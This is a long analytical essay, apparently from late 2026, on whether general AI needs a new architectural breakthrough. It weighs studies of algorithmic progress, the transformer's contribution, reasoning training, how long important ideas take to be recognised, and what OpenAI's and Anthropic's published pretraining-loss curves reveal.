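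These scores measure speed, so they bear on premise 1 only indirectly. Todd's explanation of the speed is more relevant. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses would all keep working through 2028. So far they have, so anyone who expected their gains to stop in the past 18 months without a new design was wrong.

### Why ten fallen barriers don't settle the eleventh

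People joke about a confident claim that AI will never do something once AI does it, but they soon forget correct claims that some method would lead nowhere. LeCun comes off badly in most collections of failed predictions. Yet in the same 2022 interview he said that training a network to fill in missing parts of text or video was the best available route to intelligence, and this is close to what pretraining does. The AI Forecast Ledger instead logs the loudest public predictions, which tend to be optimistic, so its record makes the optimists look foolish.

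Surveys with questions fixed in advance are fairer, but they have a bias too. Researchers build tests that current models fail but that they think later models might pass, because a test on which every model scores zero for decades is useless. Models will therefore eventually pass most tests, even if current designs lack something essential.

Reasoning training also accounts for much of the success in four rows of the table, so counting those rows as four independent pieces of evidence against premise 1 overstates the case. Suppose someone thinks the premise is 50% likely to be true, and that each success is 1.5 times as probable if the premise is false as if it is true. Four independent successes would lower that 50% to about 16%, but if all four are really one event, it would fall only to 40%.

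Even a perfect record wouldn't guarantee the next success. Under Laplace's rule, if developers have overcome ten barriers out of ten, the chance that they will overcome the eleventh is 11 in 12, or 92%. But general AI requires overcoming every remaining barrier, and the chance of overcoming all of the next five is 11 in 16, or 69%. The rule also assumes that the remaining barriers are like the earlier ones, which is doubtful because developers deal with the easier ones first.

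A barrier that many people identified early and that remains unsolved deserves more weight than one proposed last month. The best candidate is learning quickly from experience and retaining what was learned. Russell listed it in 2019, LeCun made it his main complaint in 2022, and Sutskever and Hassabis have both raised versions of it since. AI companies have had strong reasons to solve it in that time, but so far they have mostly worked around it.

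## How much past AI progress came from single breakthroughs

Nearly all the abilities AI has gained since 2019 depend on one architecture, the transformer, introduced in 2017. Further progress may have to wait for a similar breakthrough if the transformer accounts for most of those gains, but may not if they came mostly from years of smaller improvements. Researchers' estimates of the transformer's benefit differ about fiftyfold at similar amounts of training compute.

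### Progress from 2012 to 2026

AlexNet, which made deep learning popular in 2012, was a convolutional network, a type that Yann LeCun had used to read handwritten digits in 1989. The main changes between the two were faster chips and a large supply of labelled pictures. For the next few years, most language models were LSTMs, a design from 1997. The transformer replaced them, and every later step in the table kept its basic design.

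| Years | Main step | Design | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | New field of method, built on an old kind of network | Labelled pictures, faster chips |
| 2013–2016 | Recurrent language models | Old | More compute, better training |
| 2017 | Transformer | New architecture | Attention, parallel training |
| 2018–2020 | GPT-2, GPT-3 | Transformer | Much larger models, more text |
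| 2022 | Chinchilla, ChatGPT | Transformer | Better balance of size and text; human feedback |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Transformer | More compute |
| 2024–2025 | o1, o3 | Transformer | Reasoning training |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Modified transformers | Mostly undisclosed |

The last row is the hardest for outsiders to explain because OpenAI hasn't said why its pretraining loss fell unusually fast this year.

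### An estimate from 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered results for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they had the date, the number of weights, the amount of training text, and a score for predicting standard collections of English. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which weights and training text become more useful every year:

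*L* = (*A*/*N*^α) × e^(−*at*) + (*B*/*D*^β) × e^(−*bt*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *a* and *b* are the rates of improvement. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same number of weights and the same amount of training text, the formula counts the difference as better algorithms. In this study, that means any improvement other than more weights or more training text, including cleaner data.

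By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Developers also increased compute about a millionfold. Because such gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms, so a hundredfold gain counts for twice as much as a tenfold one. On that scale, compute accounts for about 58% of the total and algorithms for the rest.

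To estimate the transformer's share, Ho and colleagues let their formula reduce every transformer's loss by a fixed percentage, and the best fit was 4.6%. On these figures, loss falls by only about 1.6% each time compute doubles, so an older architecture would have needed about 7.2 times the compute to reach the same loss. The confidence interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7. A sevenfold gain is about 20% of all the algorithmic gains of those nine years, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. It is about 8% of the total gains once increases in compute are included.

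They also attributed 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and an early transformer from 2018 to more weights, and 21% to better algorithms. Between that transformer and GPT-3, they attributed only 7% of the improvement to better algorithms.

These results suggest that the transformer was important but not decisive. But the method is poorly suited to detecting a decisive idea, because its formula assumes algorithms improve at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues warn that the method can't reliably measure single innovations or progress over short periods. They also didn't observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any two models in their data.

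They checked whether the pace of progress changed after particular years. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but other cutoff years made little difference, and progress did not slow down after the transformer arrived. They took this as a reason to doubt that the transformer was a pivotal innovation followed only by lesser ones.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced parts of it, such as the procedure for adjusting the weights and the method of recording word order, with older versions. They then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the network with all of them improved on an LSTM by only 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate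 gains together.

That is far below 22,000. To explain the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how fast each improved with compute. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one.

Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^−α for LSTMs and *C*^−β for transformers, where *C* is compute and β is larger than α. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(β/α), so the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to *C*^(β/α − 1). Figures in the study imply that this advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. An innovation whose advantage changes with compute in this way is called scale-dependent. By contrast, early and modern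 transformers improved with added compute at almost the same rate, so the later refinements were worth about as much in large models as in small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage over LSTMs at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, they estimated gains of 352 times from switching from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 times from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 times from everything else they counted. Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, the Chinchilla rule for 16% and the smaller changes for 12%.

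This is the best quantitative support for people who stress breakthroughs. If it is right, six years of work on the transformer's parts contributed little to efficiency compared with the original idea. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may likewise depend on fundamentally new architectures.

The exact numbers are much less certain than the pattern. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. Training it by the Chinchilla rule would take about 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 figure is for training runs that use about 100,000 times as many. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the improvement if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than estimated. But researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and nobody has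 put similar effort into LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had followed the earlier rule, which is unclear for many models.

For training runs of about 10²² operations, Ho and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 6.6 times, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352 times, a roughly fiftyfold difference. Much of that difference probably comes from their assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that transformers reduce loss by the same percentage at every scale, which makes the advantage nearly constant. If the advantage grew with model size, their formula could have attributed the growth to the passage of time. That would also explain why progress didn't slow after 2017, since the transformer's benefit would have kept rising with compute. An earlier comparison of translation systems, which Ho and colleagues cite, found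 that a transformer matched a 2014 design with 61 times less compute.

Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, however, so at that rate it would take a little over four years to make up for not having the transformer's 352-fold saving. A delay of a few years isn't enough to support Premise 1, which holds that refining present designs can't produce general AI at all. The four-year figure is probably too low, though, because it assumes that developers could have trained enormous LSTMs, which make poor use of parallel chips. The transformer made the extra compute usable as well as reducing how much was needed, and estimates of operations saved measure only the reduction.

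### Better text and many small changes

A third set of experiments covers models that came after the transformer. Patel and Han took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, because the training texts differed and loss on a fixed text would have been an unfair measure.

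At 10¹⁹ operations, the better text helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the better recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. Together they come to about 44 times in six years, or a doubling roughly every 13 months. The 2019 baseline was already a transformer, so this large gain is an estimate of what people can achieve between changes of architecture. The transformer itself may still have brought a very large gain. The factor of 3.7 for recipes is fairly close to the 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues found for small changes, although the methods and dates differ.

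The models were tiny by commercial standards, and Patel and Han think data quality might matter less in large ones. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can train on almost any text and still learn what is useful. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which makes the results worse. Much of the research on models went into preventing failures that appear only in big training runs, such as running out of memory or weight adjustments growing out of control. This work saves little computation in a small experiment, but large models might be impossible to train without it.

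Gains from data may not last, either, because developers can filter a fixed supply of human writing only so many times. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI models can extend that supply. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much small changes can speed up training when the data stays the same. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, entrants race on the same eight chips to train a network with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a target loss on a fixed collection of text. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three within a year, a fifteenfold improvement, without replacing the transformer.

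Even here, some steps mattered much more than others. The third record introduced Muon, the procedure for adjusting weights mentioned earlier, and the twelfth introduced a faster way to compute attention. Until about the twelfth record, the time fell by about 43% each time the number of records doubled. After that, it fell by about 31% per doubling, as entrants competed over seconds. Entrants still found new ideas, including a change to the attention mechanism in the 58th record.

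Some of that speedup came from making better use of the chips, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. More importantly, only improvements that work at small scale succeed in the speedrun, so it is very unlikely to produce another scale-dependent advance like the transformer.

### GPT-4o and o3

All four measurements cover pretraining, so they omit the largest publicly known change in training since 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, have similar pretraining loss. But GPT-4o scores about 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while o3 scores 147.

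*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind the index. The method places every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the gain of about 20 points from GPT-4o to o3 is about as large as the gap between those two models. The best models without reasoning training improved by about six points a year. At that pace, a 20-point gain would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI made it in 11 months.

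Better pretraining can't explain much of this if the loss hardly changed. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the reasoning the model does before answering by another factor of ten.

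The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose which pretrained model underlies each reasoning model, so outsiders have to guess from the reasoning model's price and knowledge cutoff. The extra reasoning also makes each answer more expensive. And many of the tests in the index have answers that a program can check, and reasoning training improves performance most on tests of that kind. On work that is harder to grade, the difference between GPT-4o and o3 may well be smaller than the 20-point gap suggests.

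In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that roughly half of the recent progress in these models came from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of the leading companies' closed models.

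Reasoning training isn't a design breakthrough under the working definition, but it was a single advance, and it raised this index by as much as several years of earlier progress had. People who say that AI advances in jumps can fairly cite it, but it is no reason to think the next jump must come from a new architecture.

### The acceleration of 2024

The effect was large enough to speed up the whole field. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

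The April date counts against reasoning models as the explanation, because the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, didn't come out until September. But a break in a fitted line is hard to date precisely, especially because the ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In its later study of four measures, Epoch AI got the best results on three by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

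The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it was steady throughout. This could mean that the acceleration is limited to the kinds of work companies have trained for, although the comparison uses only about a year of earlier WeirdML data. The three measures that showed acceleration all concentrate on mathematics and programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks.

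The pattern changes when the data are split by company, as nostalgebraist did in late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, which put the company in the lead, so for a while its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

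Each company doubled its pace only once. If two separate causes had each doubled the pace of the whole field, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that both accelerations had the same cause, large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later.

METR, by contrast, attributes most of the second acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't properly check METR's explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had more than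 one plausible interpretation.

OpenAI's next few models should help to show whether AI research assistants or reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration. If research assistants caused it, OpenAI, which has similar assistants, should speed up a second time. If reasoning training caused it, OpenAI has already had its speed-up. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests a second cause, because developers measure that loss before reasoning training starts, so reasoning training can't directly lower it. But a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that ability is rising faster, and the fall could also come from bigger training runs.

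### What a trend line can hide

A line through the industry's best scores follows whichever company is ahead at the time. If one company's burst of progress ends as another's begins, the line can stay almost straight even though no single company improved steadily. Someone who saw only that line might conclude that progress comes from steady, small improvements.

Scale-dependent innovations can produce a smooth trend from even fewer events. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who adopt a mixture-of-experts transformer, then only scale up their training runs at the usual rate. The efficiency of their method appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The LSTM comparison makes a single discovery look like continuous progress for as long as compute keeps growing.

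Comparisons over short periods are less misleading. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. At the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the gain would have been only 2.5 times, so the growth in compute inflated the result, but not by much. Davidson thinks companies probably compare their methods every few months, which would keep the distortion small. The distortion is much larger in studies that compare today's models with the LSTMs of a decade ago.

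Steady growth in compute can also hide jumps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compute grows fourfold every year and that every third year a new idea makes it ten times as effective. Over nine years, effective compute rises about 260 million times, or 8.6 times a year on average. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line through the years with a new idea is never more than five times higher than the result for any other year. That gap looks like noise because the chart covers more than eight factors of ten.

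If the ideas then stop, average growth falls from 8.6 times a year to 4 times a year. Forecasters are unlikely to notice for the first two years, because gaps that long between ideas are normal. In the third year the result is ten times lower than the line predicts, but a forecaster may still attribute that to a late release. Anyone who extends such a line to 2031 is assuming that new ideas will keep arriving at the same rate, even if they don't believe in breakthroughs. In AI, though, the publicly known jumps since 2017 have been in training and data, so a forecast can assume more of them without assuming a new architecture.

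## Whether a decisive breakthrough would be noticed

Premise 2, that we would know if somebody had already made the missing breakthrough, could be false because people are slow to recognise ideas or because companies keep them secret. Either would lower *v*, the earlier model's probability that the public would know about such a breakthrough.

### How long recognition has taken

The transformer's designers presented it in December 2017 at an ordinary poster session of the field's main conference, where it won none of the three best-paper awards. The poster drew a crowd, and translation researchers took up the design quickly, but they saw it as a better translation system that needed less computation to train. Most language researchers recognised its wider importance in 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model and Google released BERT, a transformer for analysing text. Many other people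 recognised it only in 2020, when GPT-3 did tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. General agreement that the transformer was a breakthrough therefore came between one and three years after it first appeared.

Some earlier ideas waited much longer.

| Idea | First published | General recognition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 16 years |
| LSTM networks | 1997 | About 2015 | 18 years |
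| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020–2022 | 5–7 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018–2020 | 1–3 years |

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to a network's error, working backward from the output layer by layer. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to networks. Few AI researchers paid attention until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks could use it to learn useful internal representations.

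Specialists knew about LSTMs, which won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009, but LSTMs needed more data and faster chips than most people had. Google adopted them for speech recognition in 2015 and for translation a year later. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture, mainly needed a better training method. Researchers at Berkeley found one in 2020, and popular image generators followed in 2022.

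Only backpropagation was overlooked, because the people who had the method and the people who needed it worked in different fields. An idea that only needs more hardware is less likely to be held back today, when a few companies have enormous numbers of chips, but those chips don't help if nobody at the companies has read the paper describing it.

Qing Ke and colleagues measured how common late recognition is across science in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). For each of about 22 million papers, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. They then added up how far the paper fell below that line in each year between, dividing each gap by that year's citations if there were more than one. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40 citations in five successive years would fall 10, 20 and 30 below the line in the middle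 three years and score 60, while a paper that rose steadily to 40 would score zero.

The scores spread smoothly over a huge range, with no natural gap between papers recognized late and ordinary papers, so late recognition is a normal part of science. For example, a 1958 method for making graphite oxide attracted little notice until about 2007, when research on graphene made it useful. The study doesn't show how common late recognition is among ideas that would be worth billions of dollars to whoever used them first. Citations can also miss an idea that engineers use without writing papers about it.

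### Obscure until very late

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a fairly simple and far more powerful core of intelligence is still undiscovered, and cites the human cortex as proof that it can exist. He expects that it will take very little research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence. If he is right, the decisive work could look like a few obscure papers until very late.

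Byrnes reasons that language models imitate people, so even a weak one can do something useful with what people have written. A system that doesn't imitate has to work nearly everything out for itself. He thinks that making such a system relevant at all is only slightly easier than making it superintelligent. He also expects it to need alarmingly little computing power, in which case nobody could spot it by watching for new data centres.

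Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that general AI needs a new design. But if the rest of his argument is right, not having seen one yet isn't good evidence that general AI is far off, because the field would look much the same two years before general AI arrives as it would twenty years before.

The history of systems that learn without imitation only partly supports him. In 1992 the program TD-Gammon reached close to expert level at backgammon by playing against itself. DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari games learned from the screen and the score, and Google bought the company within weeks. AlphaZero followed in 2017. None of these programs was remotely general, yet each attracted attention. A new approach to learning would probably also do something impressive in a narrow area before it became general, though people might well dismiss it as another game-playing program.

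Byrnes considers the objection that if a much more powerful approach existed, someone would already have found it. The weaker claim that someone would notice it soon after publication is more plausible, because so much money and attention now goes into AI. A company that missed a breakthrough like the transformer could lose its business, so it has good reason to test any promising paper. The shrinking lags in the table seem to support this.

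But recognition lags are bound to look short for recent ideas, because we can't yet count the ideas that people will recognise later. Suppose people recognise half of all important ideas after two years and the other half after twenty. A list of recognised ideas from the past nine years would contain only those recognised after two years, so the average lag would look like two years, although the true average is eleven.

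Money and attention also go mostly to the transformer. A researcher with a modest improvement to it can expect companies to try it within months, while one with an unfamiliar way of learning must first persuade them to use chips on something that may perform worse at first. Small trials can also mislead, since the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was far smaller in small experiments than its estimated advantage at commercial scale. The lag is therefore likely to be a few years at most for a new deep learning architecture, but it could still be ten or more for an unfamiliar way of learning.

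### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, the layout of the network and the mixture of training text. OpenAI left all of these out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, but outsiders did not report until mid-2023 that it was a mixture-of-experts model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. Under such a policy, Google might have published the 2017 transformer paper late or not at all.

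OpenAI was using reasoning training before it announced the method. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry. The project's first models, o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared that September. Outsiders therefore heard rumours at least ten months before the release, but learned little from them about the method. Chollet could still only guess at it in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published its own training recipe.

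Some companies may have used reinforcement learning heavily even earlier. In the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the median estimate for when METR's measure of task length began rising faster is spring 2024, months before o1-preview. One participant suggests the cause was an earlier form of training on checkable answers that did not yet make models write out long reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected it had been trained in a similar way.

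Using data up to November 2025, Epoch AI also dates its capability index's acceleration to spring 2024. People could therefore see the effect clearly only about a year and a half after it began. Even then, they couldn't attribute it to one cause because, as Epoch AI acknowledged in its later study, models began using more computing power per answer, undergoing more reinforcement learning and writing out their reasoning within the same few months.

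Breakthroughs of this kind don't seem to stay secret for long. DeepSeek published a rival to OpenAI's o1-preview only four months after that model came out. But OpenAI had already said publicly that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, which is a large part of what a competitor needs to know. A company that released products built on a new architecture without describing it would give competitors much less information. Even then, employees changing jobs would probably spread the idea among the leading companies before the public heard about it.

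### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The best recent case for a hidden breakthrough comes from OpenAI's pretraining losses, which Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. He admitted that publishing them showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety standards mattered more.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the loss hardly changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still. Cotra and Denain date the change of pace to February 2026. They left the internal model out of their calculation, so the faster decline they found does not depend on it.

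Their finding that loss fell about seven times as fast after that date is less exact than it looks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because whoever draws it can choose where to put the bend. With at most 13 points, one unusual model can change the slopes considerably.

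Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not allow for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.40 per token, for a total of 100. If the new one cuts the same passage into 230 longer tokens and the model is exactly as good, the total is still 100 but the average rises to 0.43. This could hide real progress in 2024 and make the early part of the line too flat, but it can't explain a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

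Testing a model on OpenAI's own code can also overstate its general improvement. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from "fairly boring work" such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it hasn't improved much at anything else.

### Two years of work arriving together

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that involves no breakthrough. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed in about March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then made several quick increases in scale with computing power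 it had not been able to use before. From labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which would have been enough time, since outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the "null hypothesis to beat", and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

The arithmetic works if OpenAI had enough room to improve. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss has a floor that no model can get below. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.154, where *C* is training compute, so each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of it. Each reduction is smaller than the last, so steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. A backlog could explain a sudden acceleration,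 which this formula would not predict from steady growth in compute.

Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, so a company that kept its compute fixed for two years and then caught up would increase it about 17 times at once. That would remove roughly 35% of the loss above the floor. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February, assuming the faster of METR's two rates, 0.156 a year. The increase in compute would explain the whole fall if OpenAI's models had started about 0.33 above the floor, but less than half of it if they had started 0.15 above. In the second case, the rest would have to come from better data or methods. OpenAI hasn't published the floor for its code, and the exponents come from other models and text, so this shows only that gw's explanation is possible.

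One detail in the data supports gw's view. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025. So during the first part of the steep fall, OpenAI may have been returning to a level it had already reached with a model that was expensive to run.

An important new idea could still have contributed to the progress. Two years of research might consist of fifty small improvements, or of forty-nine small ones and one that mattered more than all the others. OpenAI's looped layers show that it was willing to change the architecture, but outsiders learned about them with GPT-6 Astra in September and don't know whether the spring models had them too.

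### Anthropic's curve

Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Four days later, on 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test texts, so we can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

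If OpenAI alone had discovered a decisive new design, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to speed up in the same year. If OpenAI's fall was mostly a recovery from two bad years, a company that hadn't had those years should show a smaller acceleration, and Anthropic does. A mild acceleration at both companies could come from causes that affected both, such as better chips or AI systems that help with research, or from a secret that both know. The comparison is therefore evidence against a breakthrough that only OpenAI has, but not against one that spread between the companies without reaching the public.

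The timing of a speed-up can also mislead. DeepSeek had published its recipe for reasoning training most of a year before Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that this kind of training caused the speed-up, a company can make sudden progress by getting a well-known method to work at scale.

### Why the capability scores did not jump

If OpenAI had found a far better way to train models, one might expect their capabilities to jump. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capabilities index shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, as Techkoll reports. METR had some reason to expect a break, because it thinks loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

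On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a reason for the mismatch. They think models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work towards an answer. Both tests allow long answers, so a model can score higher by improving at either. OpenAI may have made most of its progress before 2026 by improving how its models use many tokens, and more of it since then by improving prediction. Overall scores could then rise smoothly even if one of these abilities had not improved for years and then suddenly began to. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and the researchers call it only a possible explanation.

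The first half is easy to accept because it fits the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ability while hardly changing the loss. Someone who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed reasoning training completely, and the fall in loss would not have been apparent from capability scores alone. The second half, about what happened in 2026, is harder to check because it requires gains from reinforcement learning to have slowed at about the same time as pretraining improved.

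The fall in loss may also not improve abilities much. When OpenAI released the data, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, nobody can say how large a jump in ability to expect.

### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can be fairly confident from the published curve that OpenAI's models began to predict its code much better in 2026, and that something in pretraining was the cause, but they can't tell whether it was a new design. Plotting the same losses against training compute, as Raschka suggests, would help. If the newer models lie on the same curve as the old ones, scale explains the fall in loss. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has found either better data or a better method. Only OpenAI could then determine which, by training its old and new designs on the same text,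 as Patel and Han did with public recipes.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, a post about METR's assessment of Anthropic, says progress can speed up because more research effort is going in, including effort by AI systems, or because each unit of effort achieves more. The less of the speed-up someone attributes to AI assistants, the more they have to attribute to progress having become easier. A secret breakthrough would make each unit of effort achieve more, but so would a well-known advance like reinforcement learning, which is Davidson's own example.

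The fall in loss should therefore make people only a little more suspicious. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI was using an undisclosed new architecture, and that such a steep fall was twice as likely with one as without. The fall would then raise their estimate to about 18%. Given what gw says about the backlog, a factor of two may be too high.

The episode weakens premise 2 more than it weakens the idea that no breakthrough has happened. The loss began to fall quickly in about February, and the public learned of it in late November because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The capability scores had not revealed the change. If a change this large in the most basic measure of a leading company's models can stay private for nine months, so could a change of architecture.

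A rough value for *v* has to account for both secrecy and late recognition. Suppose a decisive idea made by now is equally likely to be in the open literature or inside a company. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance people have recognised it if it is in the open, and a 40% chance outsiders have found out what it is if it is inside a company, through leaks, rival companies' papers or a deliberate announcement. Then *v* is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.55. Someone who agrees with Byrnes might use 40% for both chances and get 0.4. Someone who thinks important ideas are usually published, noticed and leaked could reasonably get 0.8, the moderate forecaster's value in the earlier example. The sceptical forecaster's 0.95 is much harder to justify, because it leaves only a 5% chance for secrecy and late recognition combined.

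These figures don't account for a breakthrough's age. An architecture from 2019 would have had to stay secret through seven years of leaks, staff departures and competitors' experiments, which is hard to believe. One from early 2026 would have had to stay secret for less than a year, as GPT-4's design did. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe for new architectures that companies adopted several years ago, but weak for anything they have found in the past year or so.

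## How soon a missing breakthrough could arrive and be put to use

Even if nobody has yet made the breakthrough that general AI needs, somebody could make it next year. Premises 3 and 4 together require that the wait for the breakthrough, *A*, plus the lead time after it, *L*, exceed five years. Both numbers are unknown, but simple arithmetic shows which beliefs imply a long wait.

### Waiting for one breakthrough or several

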